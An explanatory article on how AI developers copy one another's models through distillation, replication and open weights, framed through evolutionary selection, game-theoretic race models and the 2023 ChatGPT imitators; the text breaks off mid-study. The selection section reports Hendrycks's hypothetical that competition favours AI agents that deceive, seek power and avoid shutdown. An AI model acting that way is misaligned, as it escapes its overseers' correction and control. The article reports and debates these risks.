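# Copying between AI developers: how imitation of successful models shapes the diversity, pace and safety of AI

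## How copying between developers acts as selection

Copying between developers of artificial intelligence (AI) means reproducing, by any method, what made a rival's model succeed. It is common among companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The developer that first reaches a capability is the leader, one that reaches it later is a follower, and the time between them is the lag. Followers copy models that users like and that score well on tests, so the features of those models reappear in the next round of products, while the features of failed models mostly disappear. Biologists call this kind of process natural selection, and several researchers have argued in recent years that the term also fits AI development.

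### What a rival can copy

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers first train the network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. Later training uses examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Many recent models learn at this stage to write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text before a final answer. Developers also add most safeguards late in the process, including training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests and filters that block dangerous uses.

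A rival can copy a finished model from its outputs, the methods behind it or, if the developer allows access to them, its weights.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. *What is Left After Distillation?* (2024), like most other papers, calls the model that supplies the outputs the teacher and the one that learns from them the student. The method began as a way for a developer to make its own models cheaper to run. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who worked at Google, wanted to transfer what a large network had learned to one small enough to serve many users there. They noticed that the probabilities a network assigns to wrong answers contain useful information. Given a picture of a BMW, a network assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the ratio between the two shows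 how similar the network treats these categories as being to the car. So they trained the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities, which they called soft targets, as well as the correct label.

A network computes a raw score $z_i$ for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities $q_i$ like this:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature, $T$, is normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together, so the small ones are easier to see. For example, if the scores were 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot (invented numbers), the probabilities would be about 99.75%, 0.25% and 0.005% at a temperature of 1, and about 70%, 21% and 9% at a temperature of 5. The student trains at the raised temperature, then runs at a temperature of 1 after training.

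On a standard set of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors. A smaller "student" network made 146 when it learned from the labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft targets, the probabilities it assigned to each digit. The 146 is a weak baseline, since that network had none of the usual protections against overfitting. In another test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images they used to train the student. After they corrected a single number, the student's learned bias against answering "3", the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned to recognise 3s from the large network's probabilities for the other digits. A student can pick up abilities that none of its training examples show directly, which makes it hard to know what a copy has picked up from the original.

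All this happened inside one company. *Distilling Model Knowledge*, a 2015 thesis, already used "distillation" more broadly, for any transfer of knowledge from a cumbersome model to a convenient one. A company that distils a competitor's model seldom has the full probabilities for each token. The competitor's public interface returns text, in which each token is one sample from those probabilities, though some interfaces have also shown the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens. The company sends the model many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model on them as it would on any other text.

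In an example from the Google paper, a teacher might give a certain handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. Someone who saw only sampled answers would need about a million of them to see "3" once. Text makes up for some of this loss because an answer can run to hundreds of tokens and a reasoning trace to thousands, and together they show a whole worked solution.

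In replication, the follower rebuilds a capability from the leader's papers, or from guesses about what the leader must have done, without using any of the leader's outputs. It pays for its own training but saves itself the search, because it already knows that the capability is possible and often roughly how to achieve it.

The remaining route is to start from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Training such a model further costs a small fraction of training one from scratch. Developers who download it can also see its full output probabilities for any input, which makes distillation in its original form possible again.

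Similarity between two models does not prove that one developer copied the other. Similar traits can evolve independently, as eyes did in different branches of life, which biologists call convergence. AI companies read the same papers, hire from the same pool and train on overlapping text, so two of them can reach the same design independently. A company accused of copying can nearly always answer that it did so, and its accuser usually has a commercial interest in saying otherwise. Records of queries to the leader's model are better evidence than resemblance, and so are shared quirks that serve no purpose, just as the same odd mistake in two pupils' exams raises suspicion. Even so, convergence is hard to distinguish from replication, because a company that hears of a rival's success and guesses at the method looks, from outside, much like one that had the idea itself.

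### The conditions for selection

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out what a population needs if natural selection is to act on it. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies his conditions to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in the United States, and his wording of the conditions mentions neither genes nor living things:

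- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
- Retention: later versions tend to resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: different variants spread at different rates.

Models easily meet these conditions. They differ in size, programming skill and how readily they refuse requests. A new model usually takes over data, code and design from the one before it, and copying carries the same things between companies. Hendrycks points out that retention does not require biological reproduction, only some likeness between one version and the next. Even an AI trained from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse the architectures and datasets that worked. Models also differ in fitness, since some attract millions of users and many imitators while others attract neither.

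Developers' practices are a less obvious case of selection, but perhaps a more important one for safety. Companies differ in how long they test a model before release, how much of their method they publish and whether they show users the full reasoning trace. Staff and written policies carry these practices from one release to the next. Rivals copy the practices of whichever company is ahead and lose interest in those of companies that fall behind. Practices are retained less reliably than models, though, because a board can change a policy quickly and outsiders see only the public part of a practice they copy.

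Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of the whole process outside biology. Internet Explorer lost users as Chrome gained them, and Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which runs on the same engine as Chrome. Microsoft built its browser on a competitor's technology, much as a follower builds on another developer's open-weight model.

### From copying to selection pressure

Hendrycks expects competition to favour AI agents that deceive, seek power and avoid shutdown, because an agent with fewer moral constraints has more options. In a scenario he labels hypothetical, copying between companies is one step towards this outcome: "Corporations with less capable designs will copy more capable designs." He has no data on AI companies to support the claim. Outside the scenario, he makes the same point about competitors that imitated TikTok and pushed addictive short clips on their users. He also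 argues that selection has already made AI somewhat less safe. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The deep-learning systems that displaced such programs perform better but are far harder to understand. Nobody intended this opacity, but it spread as developers adopted the more successful method.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes selection pressures on AI at two levels. A selection pressure, in this sense, is anything that makes models or practices with some traits spread more than those with others. At the first level, gradient descent acts on a single model, rather as growth shapes a single organism. At the second, the choices of developers, consumers and regulators influence which models people use, ban or copy,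 and so resemble the forces that determine whether an organism survives and multiplies. Hammond and colleagues consider gradient descent the most salient selection pressure on today's systems. They say only that the replacement of models by users and developers could matter more in future.

Hammond and colleagues also separate selection pressure from competitive pressure, which can exist "even when adaptation is not possible". Two companies may compete hard for customers even if neither can change its design. Selection can also happen with little commercial rivalry, as when hobbyists download an open-weight model and share altered versions. The speed of selection depends on what game theorists call its intensity, which for Hammond and colleagues includes how quickly agents adopt their peers' successful behaviour and how quickly developers replace their models. If that is right, a shorter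 lag between leader and follower should mean stronger selection.

The effect of this selection seems to depend a great deal on what there is to inherit. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language models play a repeated game that pits self-interest against cooperation, with successful strategies passed to the next generation of players. Populations of Claude kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time, while GPT-4 started near 70% and declined, and Gemini often fell below 60%. The results differed even though every population inherited from its winners under the same rule. This was a small simulation, with five runs per model, and the players inherited strategies rather than weights.

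### Selection and transmission in one equation

The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, turns the idea into bookkeeping. Hendrycks appeals to it without writing it out. For a population of models it reads:

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z) + \operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here $z$ is a model's score on some trait and $w$ is the number of copies it leaves in the next generation. A bar means the average over the population, so $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in the average score. The covariance is the selection term, and it is negative when high-scoring models leave fewer copies. The transmission term, $\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)$, averages the difference $\Delta z$ between each original and its copies, weighted by the number of copies. It includes transmission loss, which occurs when copies don't carry over traits of the original.

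In an invented example, two of four models score 1 on a safety test and two score 0, so the average is 0.5. Each safe model leaves one copy, its own successor. Each unsafe model leaves three, its successor and two imitations by rivals, perhaps because it is more capable. If every copy is faithful, two of the eight models in the next generation are safe, and the average falls to 0.25. The equation gives the same change, since the covariance of −0.5 divided by the average of 2 copies per model is −0.25. The average fell because the unsafe models left more copies, even though no line of models became less safe.

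If the copies of the safe models lose half their score, two models score 0.5 and six score 0, for an average of 0.125. The transmission term is −0.25, and dividing it by 2 gives the further drop of 0.125.

Transmission can also increase safety. Suppose the copies of the safe models are faithful this time, and developers give the six copies of the unsafe models enough extra safety training to raise each to 0.5. The average is then 0.625, higher than at the start, even though selection lowers it by as much as before.

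The equation is true by arithmetic, so it doesn't predict anything by itself or explain why the unsafe models left more copies. The followers may have cared only about capability, and safety may have fallen because the capable models happened to be less safe. According to an appendix to Hendrycks's paper, which draws on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, a change of this kind counts as evolution of the trait by natural selection only if the trait is part of the reason some models leave more copies. With real models, even counting the copies is difficult, because nobody keeps a register of who copied what.

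### Deliberate choice

Engineers study a rival's model and copy only what they want from it. Many people think this deliberate choice, which mutation lacks, defeats the comparison with evolution. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on this difference and compare AI development to animal breeding. People made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by not breeding from the aggressive ones. Breeding involved variation, heredity and differential reproduction, but it produced the opposite of selfishness. They argue that Hendrycks starts from a minimal definition of natural selection, which breeding satisfies, and then draws conclusions that follow only for blind selection.

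Hendrycks writes in his appendix that people under competition mostly select what keeps them competitive, so a developer who deliberately picks the strongest design is still doing what natural selection would do. The narrower claim that deliberate copying is a form of selection is not really disputed. Boudry and Friederich grant that Lewontin's conditions hold even when intelligent people set all the criteria, and Boudry repeats in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that selection works as well in a computer as in living things.

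They disagree about which traits the choosers will favour. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where airlines competed fiercely and flying became much safer, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Aviation is a good counterexample to the idea that competition always reduces safety, but it depends on customers being able to see the failures, as they can with plane crashes.

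Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, doubt that AI offers the same visibility. They argue that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, and that such tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Darwin made a similar point about farmers, in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news item on the same group's work, adds that animal breeders chose traits with no bearing on their control over the animals, whereas AI developers choose for intelligence, which may weaken control. The group worries chiefly about AI that reproduces by itself. Copying between companies belongs to what Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call the human-controlled "breeder" setting,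 rather than an open "ecosystem", so only part of the warning applies. I think the point about judging by behaviour applies especially well, because a follower who works from outputs and test scores knows less about the leader's model than a breeder knows about a dog.

Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection becomes a weaker explanation as lineages mix. Animals mostly inherit from their parents, which keeps family lines separate, but companies copy from competitors, and open models make this easier. A developer may take a model's architecture from one rival and its training text from another, then add its own safeguards. The resulting model has no single parent, so counting copies requires judgement. The comparison with evolution works better for individual traits than for whole models.

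### What copying could change

If copying does act as selection, its effects should show in how much models differ, how fast they improve and how safe they are.

Copying could either reduce or increase diversity. When many developers copy one leader, their models should become more alike, and models that share a flaw can fail together. But developers also change what they copy, and cheap copying lets in developers who could never have started from scratch. Comparing the answers and errors of models would help settle the question if we know which models each was copied from.

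Copying spreads each advance to more developers sooner, but it may also leave the leader with less reason to fund the next one. Pace also depends on diversity. Hendrycks cites a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher that the rate of adaptation is proportional to the amount of variation, so a field of near-identical models would adapt slowly through selection.

Safety depends on both terms of the Price equation, which require different evidence. Estimating the selection term requires knowing whether followers prefer less safe models and looser practices, or only more capable models. For the transmission term, researchers have to test a copy against its original to see which safeguards it kept.

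## A race model in which developers copy whoever is winning

The Price equation does not explain why less safe models or practices would leave more copies. One possible reason is that skipping safety work makes a developer faster, faster developers win, and the others copy the winners. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled this process mathematically as a substitute for data on real AI companies, which they did not have. The model belongs to evolutionary game theory, which treats a strategy's payoff as its fitness. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, traces the field to 1973 work on animal contests by John Maynard Smith and George Price, who also derived the Price equation.

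### The race

Two developers race to complete $W$ development steps. In each round, each developer either follows safety precautions (SAFE), which costs $c$ and moves it forward one step, or skips them (UNSAFE), which costs nothing and moves it forward $s > 1$ steps. A developer that always plays UNSAFE finishes in $W/s$ rounds.

Along the way the developers sell what they have built so far. They share a market worth $b$ per round in proportion to their speeds, so their payoffs in a single round are:

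| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plays SAFE | $b/2 - c$ | $b/(s+1) - c$ |
| Developer plays UNSAFE | $sb/(s+1)$ | $b/2$ |

Han and colleagues mostly use a market of 4, a cost of 1 and a speed of 1.5. With these values, a developer that plays SAFE gets 1 per round against a SAFE rival and 0.6 against an UNSAFE one, while a developer that plays UNSAFE gets 2.4 and 2. UNSAFE therefore gives the higher payoff in any single round, whatever the rival does.

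The first developer to finish also wins a prize, $B$, which is far larger than $b$ and is split if several finish together. An unsafe developer runs two risks. Someone may discover that it is unsafe, in which case it earns nothing from the market in that round (the table leaves this out). It may also suffer a disaster that destroys everything it has earned. The probability of disaster is $p$ for a developer that never takes precautions, and proportionally lower for one that sometimes does.

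For developers that play the same way throughout, the average payoffs per round are:

| | Rival always SAFE | Rival always UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Always SAFE | $\frac{B}{2W} + \frac{b}{2} - c$ | $\frac{b}{s+1} - c$ |
| Always UNSAFE | $(1-p)\left(\frac{sB}{W} + \frac{sb}{s+1}\right)$ | $(1-p)\left(\frac{sB}{2W} + \frac{b}{2}\right)$ |

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) explain in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* that the prize is multiplied by $s$ because an unsafe developer needs only $W/s$ rounds, which makes the same prize worth more per round.

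With a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 steps and a disaster probability of 0.6, two safe developers average 51 each per round and two unsafe ones average about 31. When an unsafe developer faces a safe one, it averages about 61 and its rival averages 0.6. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by skipping precautions whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both skip them than if neither does.

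### The imitation rule

In most game theory, players work out their best reply by reasoning. The developers in this model look at how others are doing and copy them. There are 100 of them, racing against one another in pairs. Now and then, a developer with an average payoff of $f_A$ compares itself with another whose average is $f_B$, and adopts the other's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(f_B - f_A)}}$$

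Here $\beta$ is the intensity of selection. When it is zero, payoffs make no difference and the developer has a 50% chance of copying a rival. At 0.1, a common value in the paper, the developer has a 73% chance of copying a rival that earns 10 more than it does, and a 27% chance of copying one that earns 10 less.

A developer also occasionally tries a strategy at random. Han and colleagues assume that this happens so rarely that each new strategy either dies out or spreads to everyone before the next one appears. The outcome then depends on whether a lone unsafe developer is more likely to convert a safe population than a lone safe developer is to convert an unsafe one. In a large population, the advantage goes to the strategy that earns more against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which game theorists call the risk-dominant strategy.

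### Two thresholds

If the prize is large and the race short, $B/W$ is so much bigger than the market earnings and the cost of precautions that both can be ignored. Developers earn more when all are safe than when all are unsafe if

$$\frac{B}{2W} > (1-p)\frac{sB}{2W}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 1 - \frac{1}{s}$$

To see which strategy imitation favours, add up each row of the second table:

$$\frac{B}{2W} + 0 > (1-p)\left(\frac{sB}{W} + \frac{sB}{2W}\right), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}$$

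The 3 comes from how developers win prizes. An unsafe developer wins a whole prize against a safe rival and half a prize against an unsafe one. A safe developer wins half a prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one.

Both results agree with the paper. At a speed of 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where developers would all earn more if they all took precautions, but imitation spreads unsafe play. Below 0.33 everyone earns more by skipping precautions, and above 0.78 imitation favours safety. Including the market earnings and the cost, which the approximation leaves out, gives thresholds of 0.34 and 0.78 for the example above.

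Even above 0.78, a race that begins with every developer cutting corners could continue that way for a long time. At a disaster probability of 0.9, a developer surrounded by unsafe rivals averages 7.7 if it is unsafe too, and only 0.6 if it alone becomes safe. Safe play can spread from there only if developers happen to copy a rival that is doing worse. Han and colleagues' calculation doesn't capture this delay, because it gives the share of time the population spends in each state in the very long run.

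The lower threshold depends on measuring payoffs per round, which rewards developers for collecting the prize early even if their rivals are just as fast. If the race happens only once and only the total payoff counts, two unsafe developers split the same prize as two safe ones but add a chance of disaster, so universal safety is better at any risk above zero. The case for letting developers take risks when $p$ is low therefore depends on the value of getting the prize sooner. With total payoffs, the upper threshold becomes two thirds at any speed, so imitation still favours unsafe play over a wide range of risks.

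### More rivals and longer races

With $N$ developers in each race, the lower threshold stays the same and the upper one becomes

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{N H_N s}, \qquad H_N = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}$$

$N H_N$ is 3 for two developers, as before, and about 11.4 for five, which raises the upper threshold from 0.78 to 0.94. With more developers in a race, it is more likely that at least one cuts corners on safety and wins. If cheap copying brings in more developers, the dilemma zone in this model widens even if the newcomers are no more reckless than the existing ones.

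Han and colleagues also consider a conditional strategy, which plays SAFE in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move. This kind of reciprocity sustains cooperation in many repeated games, but it makes no difference in a short race, because the conditional developer is already half a step behind when it responds and never catches up.

The conditional strategy does help in long races, where the prize is so remote that earnings in each round matter more. With the usual values and no chance of being found out, always playing SAFE has an advantage over UNSAFE only when $p$ is above 0.64, but the conditional strategy has an advantage once $p$ is above 0.25. However, developers would earn more if they were all unsafe when $p$ is below 0.5. At the lower risks, the conflict is therefore the reverse of the one in short races, and Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking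 there. They also find that the chance of being found out affects the result in long races but speed does not, while the reverse is true in short races.

### Networks, rewards and sanctions

The model so far lets any developer race against and imitate any other. Cimpeanu and colleagues ran simulations in which developers race against and imitate only their neighbours in a network. On a square grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, almost nothing changed. In networks with a few highly connected hubs, unsafe play became much less common in the dilemma zone, though it did not disappear. The difference came from unequal earnings. A hub takes part in more races and so earns more in total, which makes its neighbours more likely to copy it. When they divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, the results looked like those from the grid.

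They then made some developers play SAFE permanently, starting with the best connected. In short races, converting these hubs sharply increased safe play among everyone else. In long races, a single committed hub, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make everyone safe, even where the risk was so low that all would have earned more by being unsafe. Many AI developers watch a few leaders, so this version is probably closer to the industry than the original. But in these simulations the developers who copy a hub also race against it, and its influence depends on its continuing to earn a lot while playing SAFE.

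In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let safe developers give up some of their own speed to slow down a rival that had played UNSAFE or speed up one that had played SAFE. If a sanction slows its user as much as its target, and is strong enough to stop the target altogether, the dilemma zone disappears. Weaker sanctions shrink it. But sanctions that slow the target a lot and the user only a little also suppress unsafe play when the risk is low and developers would earn more by taking it.

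A reward helps only if it adds more speed to the recipient than it takes from the giver. With an unsafe speed of 1.5, a reward that adds 1 to the recipient's speed and takes 0.5 from the giver's lowers the upper threshold from 0.78 to 0.67. Developers who give rewards never become common, though, because others accept the rewards without giving any.

The rewards in the paper include sharing knowledge and staff with careful developers, and the sanctions include refusing to collaborate with careless ones. A leader could therefore use permission to copy as an incentive, though the threat of refusal is weaker against followers who can learn what they need from a public chatbot. Han mentions another option in his 2023 summary, in which developers choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement and only signatories who break it face sanctions. In the simulations, this produced good outcomes without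 over-regulation.

### The race with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play the race for small sums of money. They recruited 471 participants through the online platform Prolific, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant represented a company and raced against one other participant, with the same round payoffs as in the example above (1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2). Choosing UNSAFE moved a player forward 1.5 steps, and choosing SAFE moved them 1 step. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

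Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. The winner, but not the losers, could then lose all their earnings from the race in a setback. The risk of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played UNSAFE, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

From the second round onwards, participants played UNSAFE 64% of the time on average in the 10% group and 56% in each of the other two. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that the 90% group would be more careful than the 60% group. The two groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, in the opposite direction to the prediction. The researchers had also predicted that participants' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would influence how often the participants played UNSAFE, but they found no significant effect. They added the 10% group after seeing how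 the first participants behaved, and it differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation.

In an exploratory regression that controlled for the player's own last move and the gap between the two players, the odds of playing UNSAFE were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the larger figure probably comes from pairs in which both players liked UNSAFE from the start, rather than from copying. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as causal.

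The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who were ahead played UNSAFE less often only when both players had just played SAFE, and this difference was significant only after the researchers controlled for the player's first move. In the simpler regression, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play UNSAFE.

Repeating a rival's last move is also different from the imitation rule, by which developers adopt the strategies of those who earn more. The experiment could not test that rule because each participant took part in only one race and never saw which strategies had succeeded elsewhere. It does provide moderate support for conditional play, the strategy that made no difference in the original short race. People playing for a few pounds may behave differently from the boards of AI companies.

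### Whether it helps to know how close rivals are

Participants could see exactly how far ahead or behind they were. AI developers often have to guess, and a leader may not know that someone is copying it. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, examined how knowing developers' relative positions affects risk.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. A high $\mu$ means that skill counts for more than risk-taking. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's level of safety and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$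 is enmity. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Each team works out its best choice given what the others will do, rather than imitating them.

If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins. It takes just enough care that the second team has no reason to undercut it, which works out as a safety level equal to its lead divided by $e$, up to a maximum of 1. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks. If they don't know even that, they all choose the same level. The formulas in the report give these probabilities of disaster:

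| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $e = 1$, $\mu = 2$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, $e = 1$, $\mu = 2$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, $e = 0.5$, $\mu = 0.5$ | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, and Armstrong and colleagues show that this holds generally. Public knowledge is usually less safe than private knowledge, but not when enmity and the importance of skill are both low, as in the last row.

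The rule for public capabilities is the most relevant to copying, because copying shortens leads. At an enmity of 1, a team with a known lead of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5. If a rival copies its way to within 0.25, the leader halves its safety level and the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. A leader unaware of the imitator has no reason to change its safety level, though it may lose the race. In this model, the leader therefore cuts safety when it learns that an imitator is close and raises it when it learns that a suspected imitator is far behind.

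Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a different conclusion about openness. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that breaks away can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. Danger arises only when the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then both earn money, so there is no single prize. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can sustain restraint but not constant racing, and in between either can happen.

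Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so they use information about rivals only to judge how careful they can be and still win. In Fudenberg and Koh's newer model, firms keep watching each other, and each holds back partly because the other would notice and respond if it did not. Real developers are closer to these firms because they release one AI model after another, although they keep much of their progress secret. Under Fudenberg and Koh's strategy of restraint, a firm that is behind races to catch up while the leader eventually pauses. Catching up adds no danger because risk in their model depends only on the more capable firm.

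### Copying technology as well as conduct

The developers in Han's model copy only conduct, so one that imitates an unsafe winner gives up its precautions without gaining any of the winner's technology. Distillation and replication are almost the opposite, because the follower gains capability without having to adopt the leader's safety practices.

A small change to the model shows why this matters. Suppose a safe developer that loses to an unsafe one can copy enough of the result to capture a share $x$ of the prize, leaving the winner with the rest. Suppose too that it keeps its share if the winner suffers a disaster. In a short race, imitation then favours safety when

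$$p > 1 - \frac{1 + 2xs}{s(3 - 2x)}$$

If $x$ is zero, this is the original threshold. At a speed of 1.5, a share of one quarter lowers the threshold from 0.78 to 0.53. A share of $1/(s+1)$, here 40%, lowers it to 0.33 and removes the dilemma zone. The safe developer would get that share if the prize, like the market in each round, were split in proportion to the two developers' speeds. So copying can make safety more competitive by reducing what a developer gains from cutting corners to come first. It won't if the copier gives up its own precautions to catch up, or if the copying takes most of the prize from a careful leader.

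It is uncertain how much a winner keeps in reality. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the winner of a race to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, would gain a decisive advantage over the losers. If not, AI development may be more like the long race, where ordinary earnings dominate and the chance of being found out matters more than speed.

The assumption that a disaster harms only the unsafe developer matters less than one might expect. Han and colleagues tried versions in which a disaster also destroys some or all of a safe rival's earnings. In short races the thresholds did not change, because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has little left to lose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is equally bad for every team, yet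 teams in that model still cut corners.

Neither version counts harm to people outside the race. Han and colleagues define social welfare as the developers' average payoff. If each disaster also did outsiders as much harm as losing the developer's own share of the prize would do the developer, the risk above which everyone should be safe would fall from 0.33 to 0.17 in a short race between unsafe developers with a speed of 1.5. The upper threshold would stay at 0.78, because developers who copy the highest earner ignore outsiders' losses.

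## The ChatGPT imitators of 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could read its answers, but outsiders had neither its weights nor its training data. A rival that wanted to distil it also needed a base model, which is a model trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta published the code but not the weights, which someone leaked within about a week. The leak gave universities and hobbyists a capable base model that they could train to imitate ChatGPT, which was much better.

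### Alpaca and Vicuna

A group at Stanford University released Alpaca on 13 March. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people. They gave these as examples to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model closely related to ChatGPT, and used it to generate 52,000 similar examples for less than $500. They then trained the smallest LLaMA model on these, which took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100 (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, *Alpaca*, 2023).

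Five of Alpaca's developers compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The team was "quite surprised" by the result and acknowledged that the test was small. They also found errors, such as Alpaca naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

The Stanford group allowed only academic use of Alpaca because LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use, OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models, and Alpaca lacked adequate safeguards. The group later took down the public demonstration, partly because the content filters were not good enough, but it had already released the data and the training method.

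Researchers at Berkeley and several other universities followed with Vicuna on 30 March. They trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, for about $300, on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a website called ShareGPT, so they did not need to query OpenAI's models for training data. The announcement, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), put the model at "90%" of ChatGPT's quality. The figure came from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, which gave both models marks out of ten on 80 questions. Vicuna scored 638 points in total, against 693 for ChatGPT. The team called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific" in a footnote and warned that Vicuna was poor at reasoning and mathematics.

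These prices don't include training the base model, which was the most expensive part. By LMSYS's figures, Meta used 82,000 chip-hours to train the LLaMA model that became Alpaca, and the Stanford group used another 24 to turn it into Alpaca.

### The "no moat" memo

In April Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated a memo inside the company titled "We Have No Moat". A moat is an advantage that protects a business from its competitors, a metaphor that Fortune (2023) traced to the investor Warren Buffett. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that they disagreed with it.

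Sernau thought Google and OpenAI were losing to people working with open models. He listed about a dozen developments in the weeks after the LLaMA leak, including Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala, a similar chatbot from Berkeley. In more than half of comparisons, users either preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference. Sernau gave much of the credit to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of corrections to add to them. The corrections are inexpensive to train and easy to share, and people can add their own to someone else's, so small improvements accumulate.

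He also thought secrecy was futile because researchers kept leaving for competitors with what they knew. He expected that customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free, unrestricted one was about as good. He therefore argued that Google should publish the weights of some small models. He saw Meta as the one clear winner because outsiders were improving its architecture without pay.

If Sernau was right, no leading developer could expect to stay ahead for more than a few months. Hazy Research (2023), a Stanford laboratory, agreed the next day that the technical advantage was disappearing fast, but thought Google's hold on search still protected it from competitors. Neither questioned whether the copies were as good as they looked, although Sernau called Vicuna's evaluation "suspect". Most of his own evidence that open models had nearly caught up came from the same kind of test,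 in which a person or GPT-4 chose the better of two answers.

### What the copies had learned

Later in May, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Seven of the eight authors had built Koala, so they were examining their own approach.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" used ChatGPT answers collected from the web: about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with bots on the chat service Discord. It trained three base models, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the LLaMAs with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of this material. About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated about 70% of the best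 copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

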